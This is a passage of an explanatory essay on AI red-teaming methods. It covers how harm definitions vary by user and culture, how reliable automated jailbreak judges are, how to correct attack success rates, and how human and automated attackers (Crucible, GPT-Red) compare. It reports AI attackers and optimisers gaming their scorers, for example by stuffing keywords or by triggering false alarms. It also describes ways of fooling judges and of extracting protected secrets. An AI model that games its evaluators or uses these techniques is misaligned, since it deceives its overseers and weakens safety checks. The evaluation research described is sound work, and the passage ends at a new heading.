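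The same harmful content may be worse when a chatbot gives it to an ordinary user than when an attacker extracts it, because the attacker wanted it and worked to get it, while the ordinary user may be the person it hurts. But attackers can seek out much worse material, such as weapon instructions that endanger people who have never used the chatbot. A red team that tests for only one kind of user will miss serious harms involving the other.

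Ordinary use also calls for different criteria. In one test, Microsoft's team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. One picture of a male boss and a female secretary is unremarkable, but 50 in a row would suggest a stereotype. A judge that scores one response at a time can't detect that pattern.

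For a person in distress, the harm may build up over a conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe posing as users who were grieving or considering self-harm, and working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to define which replies are risky. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used AI models to simulate vulnerable users and judge the replies. Many conversations became more worrying as they went on, and the same kind of request could be fairly harmless from one user and risky from another.

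*SAFE-Teen* (2026) examined 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, using 22 safety criteria that drew on advice from clinicians. The overall failure rate was 43.3%, and it fell to 24.9% when the chatbots had instructions that took account of teenage users. Without those instructions, failures to keep within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when a teenager pushed back on an answer. This pattern held for more than 80% of the chatbots, and a test made up of single messages would not have found it.

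The same advice can also be safe for one person and unsafe for another. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading chatbots to common questions about health and money. Professionals in those fields invented users with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness or isolation. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once without the user's profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable users, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") without the profile to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it.

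Real users may mention their circumstances, which would let the chatbot adjust its advice. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding up to five personal facts to each question, and the gap did not fully close. Their evidence is weaker because the judge was OpenAI's o3 model, and they did not formally validate its ratings against human ones. A judge that reads a long list of a user's troubles might mark down almost any advice. The researchers put more trust in the direction of the effect than in its size.

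A harm criterion for ordinary use therefore has to specify a user as well as a response. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that practitioners usually assessed risk for people in general, without separately considering groups such as children or older adults.

### One definition or many?

If harm depends so much on the user, a single definition seems unlikely to suit everyone. The best argument for one is that it makes results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues compare ranking models that different teams tested under different harm criteria to calling a new medical treatment better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. A common standard would also make it harder for a company to choose whichever definition makes its product look good.

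A common standard can serve a local purpose. *SalamahBench* (2026) tests Arabic language models using a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium, to stay compatible with other work. The paper notes that many organisations still use their own definitions, which makes it harder to compare models or reproduce results.

One argument for defining harm locally is that laws and customs differ. One practitioner working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who shows a chatbot a picture of an e-cigarette and asks whether to pack it. In most countries a yes would do no harm, but in Singapore it could lead the traveller to break the law. Parrish and colleagues argue that everyday advice of this kind poses a greater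 risk to most of the world's people than deliberate attacks do.

People's backgrounds also affect what they consider unsafe. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of these, a rater's cultural region helped predict the ratings even after controlling for characteristics such as age and gender. The effect was usually small. Across all eight datasets, region explained on average less than 5% of the variation between raters that demographics had left unexplained.

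Saakyan and colleagues then divided countries into four groups by their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. They estimated that about 10% of items would probably seem unsafe to a majority in exactly one group. A panel without that group would pass those items as safe. With a stricter threshold, the figure was about 3%. The groups are also crude, since each combines very different countries.

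More computing power won't necessarily make up for a narrow definition of harm. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that an automated attacker working from an English-centric list of harms will never reveal that the list is English-centric. Adding missing harms later, as real incidents are reported, would leave the same gaps because incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. The note says its argument would be proved wrong if an automated attacker confined to such a list found local harms as often as local evaluators do.

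A supporter of a common standard can reply that local definitions don't settle the dispute, because people in the same place also disagree about harm. Pluralis had local people rate chatbot answers in six Asian countries and territories. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was above 0.9 in Bangladesh and Singapore but only 0.35 to 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In India, four people rated the Hindi answers and four rated the Tamil ones, and all eight were Hindu. Muslims or Christians who speak those languages might have rated the answers differently.

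Local majorities can also overlook harm to local minorities. One comment in the data that Saakyan and colleagues studied praised Uganda for "fighting back" against homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters in one cultural group judged it harmful, compared with one of five in another. If the second group sets the local standard, the comment will be classed as harmless even if it harms gay people who live there.

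Saakyan and colleagues avoid this outcome by treating an item as a missed harm if even one group would find it unsafe. But this rule also covers a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church that was offensive to all five raters in one group and to none of the eight in another. A model trained to avoid everything that offends any group would refuse to produce a good deal of legitimate criticism.

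AI judges can reach different verdicts even when they apply the same standard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gave several AI judges the same six-part scoring guide and found strong disagreement, even in English. In one category, a judge built on Anthropic's Haiku model marked most answers unsafe because it held that a chatbot shouldn't give any advice in regulated fields. A fixed standard also becomes outdated. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that safety benchmarks measure harms people already recognise, so a new ability, such as persuading people to fall for scams, may need a new category.

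Definitions of harm can differ between countries without preventing fair comparisons, as long as every model in a comparison is tested against the same definition. For example, five models can be tested under Singapore's rules and ranked for use there, then tested under India's rules and ranked again for use in India.

Parrish and colleagues partly address this by giving each answer two separate ratings. The safety rating covers physical danger, material harm and acts that are illegal under local law. The cultural appropriateness rating covers local manners, beliefs and taboos. Advising someone to give a clock as a present is safe everywhere, but inappropriate in Chinese-speaking cultures, where the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. Separate ratings let a developer see whether a model's answers are dangerous or only culturally inappropriate.

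Local tests make results harder to compare between countries. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two annotators in each country rated how closely each proposed harm was tied to that country's laws and institutions, giving the top score to harms with no equivalent elsewhere. The more a test favours such harms, the less comparable a 10% failure rate in one country is to a 10% failure rate in another, because the model failed at different things. Local tests also take a lot of work. Pluralis relied on native speakers, some of them volunteers, to write, translate and check its 6,448 prompts.

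## How reliable are automated judges?

Even when everyone agrees on a harm criterion, a judge can misapply it. Suppose the online shop has decided that any promise of a discount outside its policy counts as a failure. The judge may flag a refusal because it contains the words "half price", or miss a promise at the end of a long reply. To measure such errors, researchers ask people to label a sample of responses, then compare those labels with the judge's. People make mistakes too, but the usual measures treat their labels as correct.

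### Counting a judge's errors

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked four judges on 596 responses. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao took the majority verdict as the right one. One of the judges was HarmBench's classifier, and its published scores imply these counts:

| | People said harmful | People said harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged it | 263 | 52 | 315 |
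| Classifier passed it | 7 | 274 | 281 |
| Total | 270 | 326 | 596 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. The classifier flagged 315 responses, of which 263 were harmful, so its precision was 0.835. *Recall* is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, here 263 of 270, or 0.974. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. Gao doesn't report it, but the counts give 52 of 326, or about 0.16.

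*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. The classifier agreed with the people on 90.1% of responses. The classifier flagged 53% of responses and the people flagged 45%. Two raters flagging responses at random at those rates would agree about 49.7% of the time. Kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, which gives (0.901 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is useful when harmful responses are rare, because raw agreement can then be misleadingly high. If only 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that never flags a response agrees with people 98% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

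Gao's other three judges were small general-purpose AI models told to answer yes or no. Most of the responses they flagged were harmful, but they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful responses. The last column below is calculated from the published scores and shows the success rate each judge would produce for the same 596 responses.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate per response |
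|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The comparison put the AI judges at a disadvantage because Gao used small models without tuning their instructions, and the test set was built to validate the classifier. A stronger model can do much better. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a check of 100 responses in which OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts 92% of the time and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless responses. A word filter agreed with the experts only 62% of the time and wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless responses.

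Gao also showed that an attacker can often deceive a judge without removing any harmful content, although reliably fooling the classifier required access to its internal workings.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the score at which a response counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues had an AI judge rate responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave an attack success rate of 4.6% and a kappa of 0.65 against human labels. Counting only 5s, as some published studies do, lowered the success rate to 1.3% and kappa to 0.31.

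### Why a validated judge can fail in red teaming

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that this is a poor guide to how the judge will perform in red teaming, because the attacks, models and topics change. Attacks can distort a model's output, so harmful responses may no longer look like the examples the judge learned from. Models differ in style, so a judge that works on one model may misclassify another's responses. Topics also differ in difficulty, since explicit violence is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda.

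To measure the effect, researchers in Munich and Montreal took 100 requests from HarmBench, used five kinds of attack on four open models, and collected 6,642 human labels. They labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired people to label the rest. Labellers scored each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful, even if the instructions in the response wouldn't work.

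They labelled only responses that a first judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. People considered 1,437 of these harmful, or about 22%, so nearly four in five of the first judge's alarms were false. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

The researchers then ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%. When the attacker made an undisguised harmful request, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier was as low as 45% on Llama's responses and up to 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. Changing the cutoff for labeling a response harmful would not have made the judges reliable. One of them, JailJudge, gave a harmful Llama response a higher score than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

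Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When three of the four judges misjudged a response, the fourth was also much less accurate than usual, with an accuracy of 17% in one case.

ReliableBench, one of two newly proposed test sets, keeps the 41 requests that judges handled most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. The other, JudgeStressTest, collects 971 responses that nearly every judge got wrong, for developers to use in testing better judges. The drawback of ReliableBench is that a red team that drops the requests judges often get wrong also stops testing for those harms.

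Shared mistakes also weaken the case for panels of judges. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five leading models from different companies recheck apparent jailbreaks of three Anthropic models. An attempt counted only if at least four judges called it harmful. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes flagged by the attack's own scorer, depending on the attack and the target. Individually, the judges called between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 attempts harmful. They included GPT-6 Astra Pro and Grok 4.6, so large disagreements aren't confined to old or small models. Franco had no human labels, so the study can't show whether the strictest judge or the other four were closer to the truth.

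### How bad is it really?

The coin-flip figure applies to hard cases. The Munich and Montreal researchers left out every response the first judge had rated harmless, including the plain refusals that most judges get right. The harmless responses that remained were ones the first judge had wrongly rated harmful. This exclusion also means the researchers can't tell how many harmful responses the first judge missed. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people on 90% of Gao's responses, so the choice of responses explains much of its poor performance here.

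*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more favourable results. Mu compared six judging methods on two other sets of human-labelled responses, 730 in all. The best method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Methods that asked an AI model for a single overall verdict did worse, and one had a precision of only 64.7% on the second set.

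That second set contained no refusals, so the absence of easy refusals can't fully explain the coin-flip result. JADES's developers built the first set, which may have given JADES an advantage there, but it also did better on the second. Both sets are in English and contain responses from older models.

Judges can also be too lenient. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 618 responses, most of them chosen because an automated judge had found them difficult. The person counted 494 successful attacks, while the automated judges counted 402. The main judge had assessed each response five times, and where its verdicts differed, its agreement with the person was no better than chance (kappa 0.01). Repeating a judgement is therefore an easy way to find responses that a person should read.

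### Correcting the success rate

A red team that knows its judge's error rates can correct the success rate. The judge's alarms come from harmful responses that it catches and harmless responses that it flags by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Moving the false-positive rate to the left and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

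observed rate − false-positive rate = (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

Dividing both sides then isolates the true rate:

**true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)**

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. The judge must do better than random guessing, meaning its recall must be higher than its false-positive rate. When the two rates are close, the formula divides by a number near zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.

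Suppose the shop's red team collects 1,000 responses, of which 20 break the discount policy, and its judge has the same error rates as HarmBench's classifier. The judge catches about 19 of the 20, but it also flags about 157 of the 980 harmless responses. The measured success rate is therefore 17.6%, almost nine times the true rate of 2%, and 89% of the responses it flags are harmless. Applying the formula recovers the true rate, since (0.176 − 0.16) / (0.974 − 0.16) ≈ 0.02.

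The same judge looks far better when harm is common:

| True rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17.6% | 89% |
| 10% | 24.1% | 60% |
| 45% | 52.6% | 17% |

Well-defended models are the ones with low true rates, so false alarms distort their results most.

Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest the simpler correction of multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false alarms if the red team measures precision on a sample of the same responses, but it doesn't add back harm the judge missed. A precision figure from another test can be badly wrong, because precision depends on how common harm is. The classifier's precision was 0.835 in Gao's data, where 45% of responses were harmful, but it would be only 0.11 in the shop's. Multiplying 17.6% by 0.835 gives 14.7%, which is still seven times the true rate.

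A judge's recall and false-positive rate don't depend on how common harm is, as long as the judge treats harmful responses the same way in the labelled sample as in the test, and does the same for harmless ones. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen formula stayed accurate when the sample and the test had different true rates, but the other corrections they tried did not.

But a judge may not behave the same way in both tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy changed with the model, the attack and the topic, so a red team needs human labels for responses like the ones it is testing. It needs many labels when harm is rare. Gao's sample contained only 326 harmless responses, so the classifier's false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 20%. For the shop, a false-positive rate of 12% would imply that almost 7% of responses were harmful, while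 any rate above 17.6% would make the formula's answer negative. With so few labels, the correction can show that the reported figure is far too high, but it can't estimate a true harm rate of 2% accurately.

A red team could instead use its human labels to estimate the success rate directly. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than any of seven corrected AI judges. On an easier task, a corrected AI judge did better than human labels alone.

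### Attackers that learn the judge's mistakes

OpenAI's attacker models found a gap in a scoring program during training. An attacker can exploit an AI judge's errors in the same way, because false alarms may be easier to produce than real successes. For example, if a judge flags any reply from a shop's chatbot that contains "half price", an attacker can score by getting the chatbot to answer "I can't offer half price".

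*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a system can exploit a scorer's mistakes by selecting among many outputs or rewriting a prompt, as well as by adjusting a model's parameters through training.

Best-of-N, one of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at a request and counts a success if the judge flags any response. In one comparison, it looked like the strongest attack, but correcting for the judge's false alarms made it the weakest. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

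Even with a low false-positive rate, false alarms add up over many attempts. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to the 20 hardest prompts, and almost all the jailbreaks it reported on those prompts were false. At that rate, assuming independent errors, 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

It is harder to show that a trained attacker has learned to exploit its judge. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against the safety filters of a financial-services system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In 274 of the attacks that the judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, scored as successes, its explanation suggested that it had credited the wrong thing. One of the researchers reviewed these cases and concluded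 that the attacker had missed its assigned goal in all of them.

These cases prove that the judge rewarded failures, but they don't show how often it did, because the researchers selected cases that already looked wrong. The cases also don't prove that the attacker learned to cause the errors. A different judge, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. On a broader set of responses, Jev also rejected about a third of the successes that Opus had credited, but nobody checked how many of the rejected ones were real successes.

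*A Coin Flip for Safety* also hints that attackers may exploit the judge. It followed several attacks and found no consistent rise in how harmful people considered the responses as the attacks progressed. But it studied only responses that a judge had flagged, so most of the targets had probably already stopped refusing, and any earlier progress would not appear in the data.

Clearer examples of systems exploiting an AI judge come from outside red teaming. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated system that rewrote another model's prompt to raise that model's score from an AI judge. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the system had the model begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The score rose even though the passage added no meaning. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on an AI scorer's ratings of their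 reasoning. The models' scores became nearly perfect while the accuracy of their answers stagnated.

One precaution is to train the attacker with one judge and test it with another. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this and also had people check the results. A second judge offers less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

### Tasks that judges do well

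Judges are much more reliable when they have a narrow question to answer and concrete evidence to examine. *SynChain* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents that operate computers, used a judge that looked at what the agent had done. People who didn't know the judge's verdicts reviewed 100 randomly selected runs, using the task description, the activity log, the agent's final response and any files it had produced. They agreed with the judge on 96 runs, for a kappa of 0.911. In the other four, the judge had raised a false alarm.

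Automated judges produce similar results on narrow technical questions outside red teaming. In *CheckerBench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 assessed software tools that look for faults in code. It agreed with the majority of human raters on 92.7% of 600 judgements, with a kappa of 0.85.

Some outcomes don't need an AI judge. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) includes tests in which an agent might click on a planted pop-up, and a program can check whether the click landed inside it. The shop could likewise check whether its checkout applied an unauthorised discount. That would be more reliable than asking an AI model whether the chatbot had promised one, although it would miss promised discounts that the checkout did not apply.

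Automated judges tend to agree less with humans when a criterion requires interpretation. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three AI judges on chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The criteria included whether a reply reinforced a delusion or failed to refer the user for help. Kappa against the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for the three judges overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. A red team that uses several criteria therefore needs to check its judge on each one.

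## Do automated attackers find more than human ones?

Automated attackers have usually succeeded more often than people when the goal is fixed and a program can check the result. Two large comparisons suggest this, a study of a public hacking website and OpenAI's test of its attacker model, GPT-Red. In both, the people and the automated attackers worked under different conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from automation. There is much less evidence on which of them is better at noticing a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

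### What makes two success rates comparable

Two attackers' success rates are comparable if both had the same goals, the same access to the target and the same number of attempts, and were judged by the same harm criterion. Suppose the online shop hires a tester, who talks the chatbot into three of ten forbidden discounts, and an attacker model then gets eight. The higher score doesn't show that the model is the better attacker if it had 200 attempts at each discount and the tester had five, or if only the model could read the chatbot's hidden instructions.

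Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the chance that an attacker achieves a certain kind of goal in one attempt. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, a condition the researchers call *conceptual coherence*. Collecting more data can't fix a mismatch, such as comparing the chance of success in one attempt with the chance of success in 200.

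The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

An attack that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published experiment on Llama 2, in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals and an established one on 31%. The new method collected 392 responses for each goal and selected the most promising one, while the established method collected only one. Much of the new method's lead may have come from its 391 extra attempts.

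Repeating a request can often succeed even without a jailbreak. The same researchers sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, with the model set to give highly varied answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Another team had earlier tested 17 jailbreak methods on that model with about 50 attempts each. Its best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But an automated attacker's success rate is evidence of skill only if it clearly exceeds what plain repetition achieves.

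The formula can mislead when some goals are much harder than others. If two of ten goals always succeed and the other eight never do, the success rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after ten. If every goal instead has a 20% chance on each attempt, the rate rises from 20% after one attempt to 89% after ten. When Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's answers more varied, the average success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate over 49 attempts climbed because more requests had at least a small chance of working.

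The choice of goals matters as much as the number of attempts, because any attacker, human or automated, will look strong if its goals include requests that don't clearly violate policy. The 160 requests were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, but some only asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about politics a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

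Judge errors can also create a false gap between two success rates, even if the judge is equally accurate on both sets of attacks. In one of the researchers' worked examples, a judge was 80% accurate on each of two targets, and the true success rate was 50% for both. The measured rates were 46% and 60% because the judge made different kinds of mistakes on each target. The same could happen when comparing two attackers.

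### Crucible: people with and without scripts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed attacks from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI models. The researchers work for Dreadnode, the company that built the site and also makes automated red-teaming software. A typical challenge asks the user to extract a secret that a model has been told to protect. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them, and the site supplies sample code. The site verifies each solution, so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

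The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, over 400 days ending in March 2025. Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 69.5% of the cases in which they automated at least some of the work, and 47.6% of the rest.

The paper also puts the use of automation at 5.2%, which it describes in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of attacks. The figure appears to be a share of cases, where a case is one user trying one challenge. Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, which makes about 6,630 cases, and 347 of those involved automation. The automated share of attempts must have been much larger, since automated sessions were longer.

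**Automation or persistence?** Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded. Across all challenges, the median number of attempts per user was 18 and the mean was 128. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, 18 attempts would give about a 30% chance of at least one success, and 128 would give about 92%. A user who keeps trying would therefore do far better than one who soon gives up, even if both send equally good messages.

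The challenges were far from equal, though, and the benefit of persistence depends on the difficulty:

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 18 attempts | At least one success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03%, the hardest challenge | 0.5% | 4% |
| 1.97%, all attempts together | 30% | 92% |
| 28.14%, the easiest challenge | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

The overall average also depends heavily on a few users and challenges. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total, and the hardest challenge received 55,201.

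It is unclear how many more attempts the automated users made. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. But they counted 868 automated sessions, which at that average would total about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset. If the figure for manual sessions is right, automated sessions averaged roughly 72 attempts, still nine times the manual average, and accounted for almost 30% of all attempts.

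Users didn't report whether they had automated their work, so the researchers had to infer it. They first labelled sessions as automated if they had more than 1,000 messages in total or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if they had ten or fewer. For less obvious cases, they used a statistical classifier, which relied most heavily on the number of messages, and then two AI models. The AI models often disagreed, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identifying 881.

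Using session length in this way ties the label to the result. Someone who sends three messages and loses interest counts as a manual failure, while someone whose script works on the third message may count as a manual success. The first case lowers the manual success rate and the second raises it, and nobody knows which is more common. Casual visitors probably lower the manual rate, since 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. A single automated session also moves all of a user's work on that challenge into the automated group, including any solution the user found by hand.

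**Did users automate easier challenges?** Mulla and colleagues suspect that users automated hard challenges more often, since few people will write a script for a challenge they can solve in five minutes. The paper's results for each challenge allow a rough check. If manual users had spread their efforts across the 30 challenges in the same proportions as automated users, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. The mix of challenges therefore does little to explain the gap between the two groups.

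Differences between the users could explain much more of the gap. Those who automated knew how to program, or at least adapt the sample code, and cared enough to do so. They might have done better than average by hand too. The study can't separate the benefit of a script from the abilities of the people who write scripts.

The results for mixed approaches have the same problem. Users solved 76.9% of cases with automation alone but only 63.1% when they combined it with manual sessions. Manual work may have added nothing, but it is equally possible that many people turned to a script only after failing to solve a challenge by hand, which would leave the mixed group with the harder cases.

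Manual users had a higher solve rate than automated users on five of the 30 challenges. On the most popular one, which 831 people tried, their solve rate was 33%, compared with 27% for automated users. Some of their other leads are based on only a handful of automated users.

People were also faster when they succeeded, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes with automation. (The paper reports this as 5.2 times as fast, but those medians give a ratio of 7.7.) On one challenge, the medians were 3.9 and 25.8 minutes. In one session, a person extracted a secret on the 12th attempt, while an automated session on a different challenge failed 613 times before it succeeded.

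This speed advantage partly reflects which challenges people solved by hand, since they had no reason to automate the quick ones. On the other hand, timing began with a user's first message, so it excluded any time spent writing a script beforehand. On challenges where the model was connected to a database or another outside system, automated users were faster by a median of 12 minutes.

Most of the targets were models such as GPT-3.5, which were old even then, and the automation consisted of scripts that users had set up themselves. Crucible therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. It provides little evidence about how an attacker model working on its own would compare with a skilled person.

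### GPT-Red against human competitors

OpenAI's test comes closer to a contest between people and an AI. Wallace and colleagues report that in the company's copy of the 2025 prompt-injection competition, the AI attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded on 84% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for humans.

The goals and the target were the same for both sides, but other conditions differed:

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
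|---|---|---|
| Choice of task | Free to switch between scenarios and models | Assigned scenarios and one target |
| Knowledge of the target | Attacked models under false names | Had trained against other OpenAI models |
| Feedback | Saw the agent's response to each attempt | Used a query tool that can also return judges' feedback and the target's word probabilities |
| Experience | Mixed | Specialised training in prompt injection |

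The 13% looks like an average over individual attacks or attackers. It can't be the share of scenarios that people broke as a group, because that share was at least 32%. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the competition, later assembled a collection of successful attacks, with no more than nine for each combination of model and scenario. It contains 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, so people must have broken at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, and possibly many more.

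The success rate per attempt can be far lower than the share of scenarios a group breaks. In the same competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but people collectively broke 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%. If GPT-Red's 84% counts every scenario in which it eventually succeeded, it should be compared with the share people broke collectively. GPT-Red may well still have done better, but by a smaller margin than 84% to 13%.

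The human and automated attackers may also have had to meet different standards. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action, its reply met the second requirement only about 53% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was about 24%. Wallace and colleagues don't say in their announcement whether GPT-Red's attacks had to meet both requirements.

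**Feedback explains part of the lead.** Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red was trained from. When it had to write a single attack without querying the target, it did about as well as the average human competitor. It did much better when it could test its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. So an AI model with no training as an attacker can beat the average competitor if it gets enough feedback. The competitors could also watch the agent respond and revise an attack before submitting it, but a person can't revise as fast as a program.

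Any comparison with human attackers depends on which humans are included. The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 people of varying experience, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. One competitor wrote a family of 63 closely related attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An average over all attempts combines that person's attacks with those of people trying prompt injection for the first time.

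The result can even reverse depending on which humans the software is compared with. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison on 29 scenarios. An automated search succeeded on 69% of them, more than the human average and more than two of the individuals. The best individual succeeded on 75%, and the participants as a group succeeded on all 29.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The test didn't require GPT-Red to find new scenarios, since people had already invented the situations, decided what would count as damage and chosen where the attacker could place its text.

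Software can sometimes find a new class of attack. An early version of GPT-Red came up with imitation reasoning notes, which Wallace and colleagues describe as novel. But human competitors had the same idea, apparently by a different route, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

### What each side does better

Automated attackers have the clearest advantage when the goal is already specified and it is quick to check whether an attempt worked. They can then try hundreds of variations, which would bore a human tester. In the shop's exercise, they would be well suited to searching for every wording that gets the chatbot to reveal a staff discount.

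People seem to be better at recognising that something is worth attacking. The most direct evidence comes from ordinary computer security, where the targets weren't AI models. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes an AI agent called ARTEMIS that missed some weaknesses human professionals had found. When the researchers gave it hints about four of them, ranging from detailed help to only the name of the machine to examine, it found each one at least once. ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but had trouble spotting the opportunities, and it tended to move on after finding a less serious weakness on the same machine.

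Mulla and colleagues make a similar distinction between systematic search, which they think suits software, and creative reasoning, which they think suits people. But their timings don't fully fit this distinction, since people were faster by a median of 13 minutes on the challenges classed as systematic exploration. The safer conclusion from Crucible is that automated users solved more challenges, while manual users took less time on the ones they solved.

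Both studies favour combining human and automated attackers. Mulla and colleagues suggest having people look for promising ideas and then having software test variations on them. The two best professionals in the ARTEMIS study worked in much this way, checking automated scan results with their own careful analysis, while weaker ones trusted the tools too much and missed opportunities. Crucible's hybrid cases don't yet prove that the combination beats automation alone.

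### A fair trial

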